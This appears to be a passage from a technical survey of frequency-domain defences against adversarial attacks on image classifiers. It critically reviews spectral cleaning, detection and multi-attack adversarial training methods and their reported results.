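A defender can also keep the cleaning step secret. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) apply the DCT to the whole image and divide the coefficients into four bands. They flip the signs of coefficients within one band according to a secret key, convert the result back to pixels and train a classifier on the altered images. They do this for three of the four bands, with up to five keys per band, and add the outputs of all the classifiers.

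Keeping the pattern of sign flips secret is meant to give the defender an advantage, as a cryptographic key does. If 1,000 coefficients can each keep or change their sign, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, far too many to guess. Flipping signs within one frequency band also leaves much of the picture recognisable. Shuffling the pixels, an earlier approach, raised the error on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 21% to 39% even with 25 classifiers. With 15 classifiers trained on sign flips, the error was 19.2%.

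The attacks, taken from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for the smallest perturbations that fool a classifier. They fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on every image. The table gives the combined classifiers' errors on the same kinds of attack. In the last column, the defence sets the coefficients in one band to zero instead of flipping their signs.

| CIFAR-10 test images | 15 classifiers, sign flips | 3 classifiers, sign flips | 3 classifiers, one band set to zero |
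| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 19.2% | 21.2% | 21.1% |
| Attack with small ℓ2 length | 20.9% | 22.4% | 23.3% |
| Attack on few pixels | 23.3% | 25.7% | 27.1% |
| Attack with small ℓ∞ size | 20.9% | 22.8% | 23.3% |

These figures don't cover adaptive attacks. The researchers assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the training data but doesn't have the key and can't access the system's intermediate results. They acknowledge that an attacker without these restrictions could bypass the defence, for example with BPDA.

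The last column casts doubt on how much the secret key contributed. A defender could use a key to choose which coefficients to remove, but in this experiment the bands were fixed, so there was nothing to guess. The errors were still within about 1.5 points of those with secret sign flips. The smallest perturbation that fools one classifier often fails on another, and that alone could explain most of the result.

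The design also leaves most of the classifiers exposed to any given perturbation. Each classifier receives an image with only one band altered, so a perturbation at a given frequency reaches at least two-thirds of them unchanged, and one in the fourth band reaches all of them. An attacker who knows the architecture and training data could also choose new keys, train substitute classifiers and look for a perturbation that fools them on average. That perturbation might well transfer to the real system without the attacker learning its key. Taran and colleagues did not test such an attack, so their results show resistance to existing perturbations but not to an attacker who plans for secret coefficients.

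### Learning how coarsely to round

*JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* places a trainable version of JPEG in front of a network and learns the step sizes along with the network's weights. Ordinary rounding would block the gradients needed for training, so the paper replaces it with a weighted average of the possible rounded values:

Q(z) = Σ iq · exp[−α(z − iq)²] / Σ exp[−α(z − iq)²], summed over whole numbers i

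Here z is the coefficient, q is the step and α controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest multiple of the step. When α is very large, the formula becomes ordinary rounding. With q = 1 and α = 5, it turns a coefficient of 0.3 into about 0.12 instead of 0. A small change near a multiple of the step shrinks to about an eighth of its size, while one halfway between two multiples becomes 2.5 times as large.

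The curve is smooth, so an attacker can compute gradients through it without a substitute. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* tested two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with attack budgets from 1 to 4. The trainable layer raised accuracy by up to 15 points under the one-step attack and up to 6 points under five-step PGD.

The smaller gain under PGD suggests that a stronger attack might reduce it further. Five steps is a weak test for a layer whose slope varies so much from one coefficient to another. Tests with many more steps, random restarts and AutoAttack would show how much of the gain remains. On unattacked images, the method raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 for the seven convolutional networks tested, and by up to 20.9 points on a set of flower photographs.

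However, the layer does not always discard information. Its effect depends on αq², which the researchers kept at 0.7 while training on ImageNet. At that value, the formula's output is within a hundred-thousandth of a step of its input, so the layer does almost no rounding and would let nearly any perturbation through. The ImageNet gains were also small, between 0.2 and 0.4 points. A trainable JPEG layer can therefore improve a classifier without providing the protection expected of coarse quantisation.

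### Patches and purification with diffusion models

Rounding works poorly against adversarial patches, such as printed stickers, which change a small area of the picture by a large amount. If a patch changes each pixel of a block by 100 grey levels in a checkerboard, the highest coefficient changes by 657, which is more than six rounding steps at quality 50, so almost the whole pattern survives. A defence against patches needs to find the affected blocks and suppress their coefficients, or limit each coefficient to the range found in ordinary photographs. An adaptive attacker can design a patch whose coefficients stay within that range. Either approach may also remove real lettering, fences and other sharp patterns, so a test needs to measure accuracy on clean pictures that contain them.

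Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise in many small steps. The model fills in lost detail based on what it has learned from other images, which should remove the adversarial perturbation.

The noise hides some frequencies better than others, so broad, coordinated changes to an image can survive it when scattered ones do not. Noise with a standard deviation of 40 grey levels at every pixel also has a standard deviation of 40 in every coefficient of an orthonormal DCT. A perturbation that raises or lowers pixels by 8 at random changes a typical coefficient by about 8, well below the noise. Brightening every pixel of a 224×224 channel by 8 changes the constant coefficient by 1,792, about 45 times the noise's standard deviation.

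Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, so the model may fill in details that belong to a different object. A frequency-guided version limits this by copying some of the input's low-frequency information back into the image as the noise is removed. This preserves the layout and colours of the scene, but it also preserves any part of the perturbation at those frequencies, at full strength if the defence copies the coefficients exactly.

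To attack the whole system, the attacker has to compute gradients through every denoising step and average them over many draws of the noise. This takes a lot of computation, and an evaluation that uses too few draws or skips steps can overstate the defence's strength. A convincing evaluation would attack the complete process, include perturbations aimed at the low frequencies it preserves, and report accuracy on clean images with the same amount of noise.

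## Detecting an attack from the spectrum of an image

A detector checks whether someone has tampered with an image, so that the system can reject it or pass it to a person. Detection seems easier than making a classifier robust, because the defender doesn't have to recover the image's correct label or retrain the classifier. Rejection helps only where the system can do without a label. A website can refuse an upload, but a car still has to respond to a stop sign that its detector has flagged. A detector can also miss attacks or reject ordinary images, and adjusting its threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other.

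### Why a perturbation may show

Suppose that in a clean photograph a typical coarse coefficient has size 200 and a typical fine one has size 2. If an attacker shifts every pixel up or down at random by 8 grey levels, each coefficient typically changes by 8. The coarse coefficient's root-mean-square size rises only from 200 to 200.2, while the fine one's rises from 2 to 8.2. A perturbation spread evenly over the spectrum therefore stands out at high frequencies, where the picture has little energy.

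*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) measures how much attacks change each DCT coefficient relative to its original value, using 200 CIFAR-10 images. For every attack tested, the relative change was small at low frequencies and much larger at middle and high ones. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that perturbations against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have nearly flat spectra, because the same change is larger relative to the smaller coefficients at middle and high frequencies.

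Attacks with an ℓ∞ budget leave a second trace, because changing many pixels by the maximum allowed creates abrupt differences between neighbours. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) measures these differences by the energy of the image's brightness gradient. On one photograph of peppers, a one-step attack of 16 grey levels multiplied this energy by 4.1 to 5.1, depending on how the detector estimated the gradient, and PGD multiplied it by 1.9 to 2.2. A smooth wave with the same ℓ∞ size changed it by 1%, so an attack confined to low frequencies might well go undetected.

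Some attacks are designed to make smooth changes. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) found that an attack that shifts colours across the whole picture puts its energy at low frequencies. When they plotted the perturbations from five attacks, the frequency features formed five separate clusters, while the pixel features mostly overlapped. This is encouraging for detection, but a detector has to find the perturbation within a picture that has its own spectrum.

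### SpectralDefense

In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) built a detector that needs no access to the classifier. It applies the Fourier transform to each colour channel of a 32×32 image and keeps the 3,072 amplitudes. A logistic regression then takes a weighted sum of the amplitudes, using learned weights, and converts it into a probability that the image is adversarial.

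They attacked a VGG-16 network and kept only the images that it classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The data paired each attacked image with its original, so random guessing would be right half the time. They trained a separate detector for each attack, using 80% of the data for training and validation and the rest for testing.

A second version applies the same method to the feature maps inside the classifier. These are small images that record where the filters in each layer of a convolutional network responded. The method uses the amplitudes or phases of the maps from several layers.

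The table shows the share of images each detector labelled correctly. The first three attacks limit the change to 0.03 per pixel. The basic iterative method is PGD without a random start. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, image amplitudes | CIFAR-10, map amplitudes | CIFAR-10, map phases | CIFAR-100, image amplitudes | CIFAR-100, map amplitudes | CIFAR-100, map phases |
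| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 98.1% | 99.6% | 97.0% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Basic iterative | 93.5% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 89.2% | 97.1% | 90.3% |
| PGD | 93.6% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 91.0% | 97.0% | 92.6% |
| DeepFool | 59.0% | 72.0% | 86.1% | 58.6% | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 54.7% | 69.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% | 87.1% | 79.1% |

The amplitudes of an image's spectrum reveal attacks that use up a fixed perturbation budget, but are nearly useless for detecting attacks that minimise their perturbation. In *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, Shah, Khakhi and colleagues (2021) report the same difference with their own Fourier detector, which was 99% accurate against one-step and PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 but 50% accurate against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet.

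The spectra of feature maps help detect small perturbations, though perhaps not because of frequency. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, Harder and colleagues found that the detector's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random attacked image above a random clean one, rose from 62% with the earliest layers to 95% with the last. In the last layers, a VGG-16's maps of a 32-pixel image are only 2×2, so their spectra are little more than sums and differences of four numbers. The detector may instead be picking up unusual activity deep in the network, for example because DeepFool leaves its images right beside a decision boundary.

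Harder and colleagues also trained detectors on one quarter of the frequency range at a time to find out which frequencies matter. Against the basic iterative method, the first and last quarters gave AUCs of 54% and 59%, while the two middle quarters gave 98% and 98.5%. The researchers conclude that attacks mostly affect middle frequencies. However, in the usual ordering of a Fourier transform of 32 values, the highest frequency is at index 16 and the later indices mirror the earlier ones. If the quarters follow that ordering, the first and last both contain low frequencies and the middle two contain high ones. This would explain why the results come in matching pairs, and it would suggest that attacks mostly affect high frequencies.

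A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so Harder and colleagues tested detectors on attacks they had not been trained on. Detectors that used image amplitudes and were trained on one of the three fixed-budget attacks kept an AUC of at least 97% on the other two. Detectors that used feature-map phases kept an AUC of about 90% when trained on DeepFool and tested on Carlini–Wagner, or the reverse. Harder and colleagues did not test transfer from the fixed-budget attacks to these two minimal-perturbation attacks.

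### The near-perfect result on AutoAttack

Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, applied the amplitude detector to AutoAttack, in most cases replacing the logistic regression with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. At the usual budget of 8/255, they report a "detection accuracy" of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet. This is the share of attacked images that the detector caught, and it does not account for false alarms.

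If half the test images were clean, the false alarms can be calculated from the paper's F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed attacks. The table lists the false alarms calculated this way for the detector that uses only the input image.

| Images | ε, in grey levels | Attack success with no detector | Attacks missed | Implied false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 100% | 0% | 4% |
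| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 100% | 0.3% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 41% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 100% | 0.7% | 29% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 100% | 8.7% | 45% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 100% | 28.0% | 67% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 99.9% | 43.7% | 55% |

On ImageNet, the detector that caught 99.3% of attacks would also have rejected more than a quarter of the ordinary photographs. An attacker could evade this detector more often by reducing the perturbation budget to one grey level. The attack still fooled the unprotected network almost every time, and the detector performed little better than chance. The version that uses feature maps was stronger at the full budget, missing 1.3% of ImageNet attacks with about 5% false alarms, but it missed 30.7% at one grey level.

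The CIFAR-10 figure for AutoAttack also probably reflects mostly the first of its attacks, a form of PGD. In standard mode, AutoAttack runs each later attack only on images that the earlier ones failed on, and the first attack probably succeeds on nearly all images when the network is unprotected. When Lorenz and colleagues ran the attacks separately on CIFAR-10, with a logistic regression as the detector, the F1 score was 94 for that form of PGD but only 60 for FAB and 64 for Square Attack. Both of the lower scores are below the 67 that a detector would get by flagging every image in a balanced test.

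In a companion study, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) compared images 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide. They report that AutoAttack, PGD and the one-step attack become easier to detect as image size increases, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner do not. On shrunken ImageNet pictures, the image-based random forest missed 11% of AutoAttack's images at 32 pixels and 4.3% at 64. But its false-alarm rate, calculated as before, rose from 34% to 39%, so part of the improvement came from flagging more attacked and clean images alike.

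Lorenz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even a simple detector catches it. Their main measure multiplies the attack's success rate by the share of attacks missed, so a detector that rejected every image would get a perfect score. AutoAttack is also not designed to evade detection, and an easily detected perturbation can still prove that a classifier makes errors within the budget.

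### What a 1% false alarm rate means

Tests with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary images understate the share of a detector's alarms that would be false in use, because real attacks are usually a small fraction of the images. If a service receives a million images, nearly all of them ordinary, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images will raise almost 10,000 false alarms, which can outnumber the attacks it catches.

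| Attacks among the million images | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flagged images that are attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

With 100 attacks in a million images and a false alarm rate of about 1%, a reviewer would go through about a hundred flagged pictures to find one attack. For half the flagged pictures to be attacks, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. A small test can't establish a rate that low, since a detector that raises no false alarms on 300 clean images could still have a true rate of 1%. The ImageNet detector above, with its implied false alarm rate of 29%, would reject about 287,000 ordinary pictures to catch 99 attacks.

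The clean images in these experiments are also unusually uniform. People sharpen, resize and compress their photographs, which changes the fine detail that the detector relies on. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) raises the problem for software that enlarges pictures, which alters high frequencies by design. A detector for such pictures has to distinguish legitimate new detail from malicious detail.

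Detection is more reliable when the defender can combine evidence from many images. A black-box attacker may submit thousands of nearly identical images from one account. If the detector flags half of them but only 1% of other users' images, the account soon stands out, even though each flag alone is weak evidence.

### Coefficients piled up at the limit

Liao and colleagues found a much cruder trace when they ran PGD directly on block DCT coefficients. In a clean image most coefficients are close to zero, so a histogram of their values has one tall peak there. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget pushes many coefficients to the limit, which splits the peak into two, near −ε_f and +ε_f. PGD on pixels flattens the peak instead.

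Their detector counts how many coefficients fall into each of five intervals between −3 and 3 and passes the five counts to a decision tree. It reached 100% accuracy for every network and dataset they tried. The histograms don't fully explain this result. If the intervals were equal, each would be 1.2 wide, but on the scaling worked out earlier the larger budget moves a coefficient by only about 0.06, so both peaks would fall in the middle interval. Either the intervals were unequal or the counts reflected some other change.

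An attacker could probably avoid the two peaks, which come from the sign step and the shared limit and are not needed to fool a network. With an ℓ2 budget, PGD would change different coefficients by different amounts. The attacker could also rescale the coefficients, as MUFIA does, so that values near zero stay near zero, or penalise any change in the five counts, using smooth approximations of them. An image 256 pixels wide has 196,608 coefficients, so there are many ways to change the image while keeping the five counts the same.

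Each restriction rules out some useful perturbations, so the attack might need a larger change to succeed. Liao and colleagues did not test this, so their perfect score applies to attackers who leave this trace.

### Attacking the detector as well

The same objection applies to detection in general. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) raised it against ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows it completely, and one who knows how the defender trained it but doesn't have the trained detector. Attackers with complete knowledge defeated all ten detectors.

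For a detector that is a separate network, the attack treats "adversarial" as one more class. If Z(x)ⱼ is the classifier's score for class j and D(x) is the detector's score, positive when it flags the image, the extra class gets the score

(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 10. The extra class then scores 12, the highest of all, if D is 0.2, but only 8 if D is −0.2. An ordinary attack that gives the target label the highest score in the combined system therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector.

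One of the ten detectors uses a network's inner layers, as the feature-map version of SpectralDefense does. It detected 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81% of their stronger attacks, with a false alarm rate of 28%, when those attacks were not designed to evade it. When they designed the attack to fool the detector as well, it succeeded with perturbations that were 34% larger on average but still invisible.

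Another detector uses principal component analysis, a change of basis that orders patterns by how much the training images vary along them. Adversarial images of handwritten digits had more energy than clean ones in the last components, much as a perturbed photograph can have more at high frequencies. The difference came from the borders of the images, which are almost always black in clean digits, and it vanished on CIFAR-10. Even on digits, an attacker could avoid detection by changing only the first components, just as a low-frequency attack could avoid a spectral detector.

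Fooling a classifier and a detector at once can be hard because a step that helps against one may undo progress against the other. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attack one model at a time and remove the part of each step that would affect the other. If the best step against the classifier is (3, 1) and the detector's score changes only along the first coordinate, the attack moves along (0, 1), which leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order.

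Two of their targets are closely related to the spectral detectors. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that has a wavelet layer in front, and flags images on which they disagree. The other, from research on hidden messages, looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels. The table shows how often an attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label without being detected, with the threshold set to give 5% false alarms.

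| Detector | Original evaluation, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wavelet comparison, CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Neighbouring pixels, ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | 100% |

Even when the wavelet detector rejected half of all clean images, the attack succeeded 76.6% of the time at the smaller budget and 98.4% at the larger one. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the pixel detector's final stage with a small neural network, so their result for that detector tests its features more than the exact published system.

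Harder and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on SpectralDefense as an open question, but its logistic regression classifier is easy to attack. Each amplitude changes smoothly with the pixels unless the amplitude is zero, so an attacker can compute the detector's gradient and use either method above. A random forest has no useful gradient, but this is gradient masking, which an attacker could get around by training a smooth substitute. Carlini and Wagner showed that perturbations can also transfer between detectors. On handwritten digits, perturbations computed on one copy of the inner-layer detector evaded a copy trained on different data up to 98% of the time.

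*Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) presents SpInShield, a deepfake video detector trained not to depend on easily altered features of a video's spectrum over time. In an adaptive test, an attacker with full access to the detector adjusted the strength of each frequency separately for every video. SpInShield's performance fell from 93.3% on clean videos to 66.0%, and the other detectors tested also did substantially worse than under attacks not tailored to them. A defence built around the spectrum can therefore lose much of its advantage once an attacker optimises against it, although this test used altered forged videos rather than photographs altered to mislead a classifier.

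Newer detectors often combine many features. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses 51, of which those based on frequency and gradients matter most, and reports high accuracy even on attacks absent from its training data. An attack designed to evade the detector is a harder test than an unfamiliar one, since the attacker can optimise the image against a fixed set of features.

Defenders can respond by training the detector against evasion. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), an attacker repeatedly searches for images that the detector will miss, and the detector learns from them. This is adversarial training applied to the detector instead of the classifier, and it likewise does not guarantee protection against attacks unlike those used in training.

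## Training classifiers to withstand perturbations in more than one representation

Cleaning and detection add a step around the classifier, while adversarial training changes the classifier itself. However, adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of perturbation used in training. To measure how much of that protection carries over from one basis to another, Awasthi and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one against ℓ∞ attacks on pixels and one against ℓ∞ attacks on DCT coefficients. They then ran both attacks on both networks.

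| Network trained against | No attack | Pixel attack | DCT attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel attacks | 80.2% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| DCT attacks | 74.9% | 11.8% | 51.9% |

Each network withstood the attack it was trained on much better than the other attack, as expected, since the two budgets are differently oriented cubes. The pixel-trained network kept more of its robustness than the DCT-trained one. This may be because a pixel budget allows much larger changes at low frequencies. If the DCT covers the whole 32×32 image, a pixel attack can move the constant coefficient 32 times as far as a DCT attack with the same limit. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Awasthi and colleagues used a limit of 0.06 in both bases, or about 15 grey levels. This is nearly twice the usual pixel budget, which helps explain the low figures.

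### Training for the worst attack

To protect one network against several attacks, Awasthi and colleagues write a separate loss for each. For attack i, let Rᵢ be the map from pixels to the representation that the attacker changes, and let Bᵢ(x) be the set of altered representations the budget allows. The loss is

Lᵢ(θ) = E[ max over z in Bᵢ(x) of L(θ, Rᵢ⁻¹(z), y) ]

This is the usual adversarial training loss, except that the attacker's representation z goes back to pixels before the network reads it. The map must be invertible but need not be linear. Training then looks for

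min over θ of max over i of Lᵢ(θ)

Minimising the largest loss prevents the trainer from neglecting a difficult attack. Suppose one network has losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0 against three attacks, and another has 1.1 against each. The first has the lower average, but the second is better under this objective because its largest loss is 1.1 rather than 2.0.

The objective compares attacks by their average loss over all images, so it doesn't directly account for an attacker who picks the best attack for each image. If one attack fools the classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but zero if the attacker can choose between them for each image. Awasthi and colleagues therefore also report accuracy under a union attack, which counts an image as correct only if all the attacks fail on it.

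### The multiplicative-weights procedure

Awasthi and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the trainer chooses a network and an opponent chooses how much weight to put on each attack. The theoretical procedure has four steps:

1. Give every attack a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their total, and train a network to minimise the weighted sum of the losses.
3. Measure the network's loss Lᵢ under each attack, and multiply that attack's weight by exp(ηLᵢ), where η is a small positive number.
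4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then average the outputs of the T networks.

For example, suppose η is 0.5 and a network has losses of 1 and 2 against two attacks. Their weights become 1.65 and 2.72, so the harder attack receives 62% of the weight in the next round. If the losses stayed the same, its share would rise to 73% in the round after that. The shares stop changing once training lowers the harder attack's loss to match the other's.

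Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and R, and that each round of training comes within δ of the lowest possible weighted loss. With k attacks and a suitable η, running the procedure for a number of rounds proportional to R² log(k)/τ² then guarantees that the combined network's largest loss is within τ + δ of the best that any single network could achieve. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of attacks, only doubling when k goes from 6 to 36.

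For a deep network, nobody can verify that δ is small, and PGD only approximates the worst perturbation within each budget. The theorem therefore supports choosing the weights this way, but it doesn't certify the resulting network.

Training and storing a separate network for every round would also take too much computation and storage. In practice, Awasthi and colleagues keep training one network and pick a single attack at random for each batch, with probabilities given by the weights. On CIFAR-10, they update the weights every five epochs, using losses on a held-out tenth of the training images. After 40 updates, they average the parameters of the last three versions of the network.

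Averaging parameters differs from averaging outputs because the network is nonlinear, but the two methods gave results within two points of each other on CIFAR-10.

### Results against six attacks

The full experiment used ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks in each basis. Awasthi and colleagues compared multiplicative weights with two simpler schedules. Round robin takes the attacks in turn, and greedy training uses whichever attack currently does the most damage on the held-back images.

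| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Greedy | Round robin | Multiplicative weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 78.6% | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| Pixel ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
| Pixel ℓ2 | 69.0% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Pixel ℓ1 | 45.8% | 53.5% | 46.9% |
| DCT ℓ∞ | 44.7% | 45.6% | 42.3% |
| DCT ℓ2 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| DCT ℓ1 | 37.5% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Worst single attack | 34.6% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
| Union of all six | 32.0% | 29.7% | 36.2% |

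The multiplicative-weights network was about 5 points less accurate against pixel ℓ∞ attacks than the network trained only against them, but 15 points more accurate against DCT ℓ∞ attacks. The two networks were about equally accurate on ordinary images, so training against a wider range of attacks did not measurably reduce that accuracy beyond the loss from adversarial training itself.

Multiplicative weights clearly beat round robin on the worst attack. The lead over greedy training is less certain, because the greedy results had a reported spread of 5.6 points around 34.6% across runs.

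The two ℓ2 rows are almost identical, as expected from Parseval's identity. They are also weak evidence of robustness, because the ℓ2 budget was only 0.1, a root-mean-square change of less than half a grey level. Only four of the six attacks in the experiment are therefore demanding.

On MNIST, multiplicative weights did far better than the other schedules, with 57.6% accuracy under the worst attack and 35.9% under the union, compared with 22.1% and 12.3% for greedy training. But the multiplicative-weights network classified only 91.4% of ordinary digits correctly, below the 92.8% of Westerbeek's linear classifier.

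The MNIST network also kept 71.8% accuracy under the pixel ℓ2 attack and 84.5% under the DCT version, although equal ℓ2 budgets should allow the same perturbations. Clipping is a likely explanation. Most pixels in a digit are fully black or white, so much of a DCT attack's perturbation can push them past the valid range, where clipping removes it. If so, the 84.5% figure overstates the network's robustness.

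Training against six attacks took 9.5 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.7 hours for pixel ℓ∞ attacks alone. The increase is only 24% because each batch still undergoes only one attack. Part of the increase probably comes from the ℓ1 attacks, which use 20 steps during training, while the others use 10.

For the figures above, Awasthi and colleagues ran the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks for 40 steps without random restarts. They reached the same conclusions with 20 restarts, but AutoAttack would probably lower the pixel figures. They trained the network on all six kinds of attack used in the test, so the results don't show how well it would withstand wavelet perturbations, colour shifts or a Gabor-frame attack.

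### Penalising sensitivity to chosen frequencies

Krishnamachari and colleagues change a network's use of frequencies without attacking it during training. Their method, Fourier regularisation, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L + λ · Σ Pₖ, summed over the unwanted rings

Pₖ is the share of the gradient's squared length in ring k of the Fourier spectrum, as in the paper's sensitivity measurements. The low-frequency version of the penalty applies to every ring whose radius exceeds a sixth of the image's width, or about 5 for CIFAR-10. Other versions encourage the network to use middle frequencies, high frequencies or all frequencies equally. Since the penalty depends on the gradient, each training step needs an extra pass of backpropagation.

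A CIFAR-10 network trained on images filtered to keep only the middle frequencies classified about 33% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with about 90% for a network trained on full images with the middle-frequency penalty.

The penalty controls how the gradient is distributed across frequencies but not its length. In the earlier example, the gradient was 3 for a slow wave and 4 for a fast one. Changing these to 5 and 0 would reduce the low-frequency penalty to zero, but the gradient's length would still be 5, so an ℓ2 attack could raise the loss just as much by moving the perturbation to the slow wave.

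Krishnamachari and colleagues saw PGD make this kind of shift, and Shao and colleagues found that favouring low frequencies did little to improve robustness. Fourier regularisation is therefore not a substitute for adversarial training. Its effect on accuracy on unperturbed images depends on the dataset.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 25 ImageNet classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 76.2% | 84.6% |
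| Low frequencies favoured | 87.1% | 62.5% | 84.4% |
| Middle frequencies favoured | 90.6% | 70.7% | 86.2% |
| High frequencies favoured | 93.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| All frequencies encouraged | 87.9% | 67.0% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 81.6% | 58.8% | 81.8% |

On the two sets of small images, most versions lowered accuracy substantially, and the low-frequency version lowered it most. On the larger ImageNet images, encouraging the network to use all frequencies raised accuracy by 4 points.

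The method helps with some image corruptions that were absent from training. A stronger low-frequency penalty raised accuracy on out-of-focus ImageNet pictures from 59.2% to 71.5%, while the adversarially trained network scored 58.4%. In simulated fog, the all-frequency version scored 59.7%, the ordinary network 44.6% and the adversarially trained one 13.7%. A network that is robust to small worst-case changes can thus perform much worse on natural changes than an ordinary one. The best penalty depends on which frequencies a corruption damages.

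### Sorting attacks by their spectra

Xie and colleagues use adversarial training, but with partly separate network parameters for different attacks. They argue that training one set of parameters against both pixel noise and colour shifts creates a conflict.

The assumption is that a network can classify an image well only if its gradient has at least a certain component along some useful direction u. The shortest gradient that achieves this points along u. If the network must also ignore small colour changes, its gradient has to be perpendicular to every colour direction, and it needs to be longer to keep the same component along u. A longer gradient makes the network easier to attack by changing the image's pixels.

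In the ℓ2 case, if a share s of u's squared length lies along colour directions, the gradient must grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − s), an increase of only about 5% when s is 10%. Under its assumptions, the argument proves that some conflict exists, but not that it is large enough to matter.

The proposed defence is called TaFD, for Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling. Training works as follows:

1. The system measures how the energy of each attacked image is divided between low, middle and high frequencies, separately for brightness and colour.
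2. It keeps a running average of these measurements for each kind of attack, and periodically groups attacks with similar averages. It also matches new groups to old ones so that their numbering stays stable.
3. A small convolutional network learns to predict the group from the image.
4. At several points in the main classifier, the system transforms the feature maps into frequencies, applies smooth masks that depend on the group, and sends the result through a convolution layer reserved for that group. An ordinary convolution runs alongside it and handles every image.

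During training, the system selects a group based on the attack used. Afterwards, it relies on the small network's prediction. The main experiment used seven attacks (two on pixel values with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, and five on colour or lighting) and six groups, so nearly every attack could have its own group.

The table gives results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. APGD is the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, here with a budget of 8/255, and ACE is a colour attack. RAMP is an existing method for combining attacks with different norms.

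| Training method | No attack | ℓ∞ APGD | ACE | Average over seven attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss over all attacks | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| TaFD without frequency masks | 75.0% | 15.1% | 34.1% | 29.4% |
| TaFD without attack groups | 73.0% | 10.0% | 28.5% | 26.0% |

TaFD had the best average without lowering ordinary accuracy. Removing the attack groups lowered the average by 5.9 points. Removing the frequency masks lowered it by 2.5 points, and more than half of that drop came from one attack, the ℓ2 version of APGD. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving attacks their own parameters, although the spectra still help to define the groups.

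TaFD also had the highest average on CIFAR-10, at 60.2% against 54.7% for the next best method. On TinyImageNet with a ResNet-34, it came second, with 12.2% against 14.1% for the best method.

Xie and colleagues retrained the competing methods and may have tuned some of them poorly. The retrained RAMP network scored 3.3% against ℓ∞ APGD on CIFAR-10 but 25.5% on CIFAR-100, which is normally much harder. Another method reached only 2.0% accuracy on unattacked TinyImageNet pictures. TaFD's lead over such results is weak evidence of its quality.

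An average can also hide a low score against one attack. By Awasthi and colleagues' standard, which is the score against the worst single attack, TaFD gets 13.6% on CIFAR-100, and a union attack could lower that further.

Xie and colleagues tested an adaptive attack designed to mislead both the small network and the classifier. With ℓ∞ APGD, the small network predicted the wrong group almost every time, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They suggest that a perturbation has to become less harmful in order to resemble another kind of attack.

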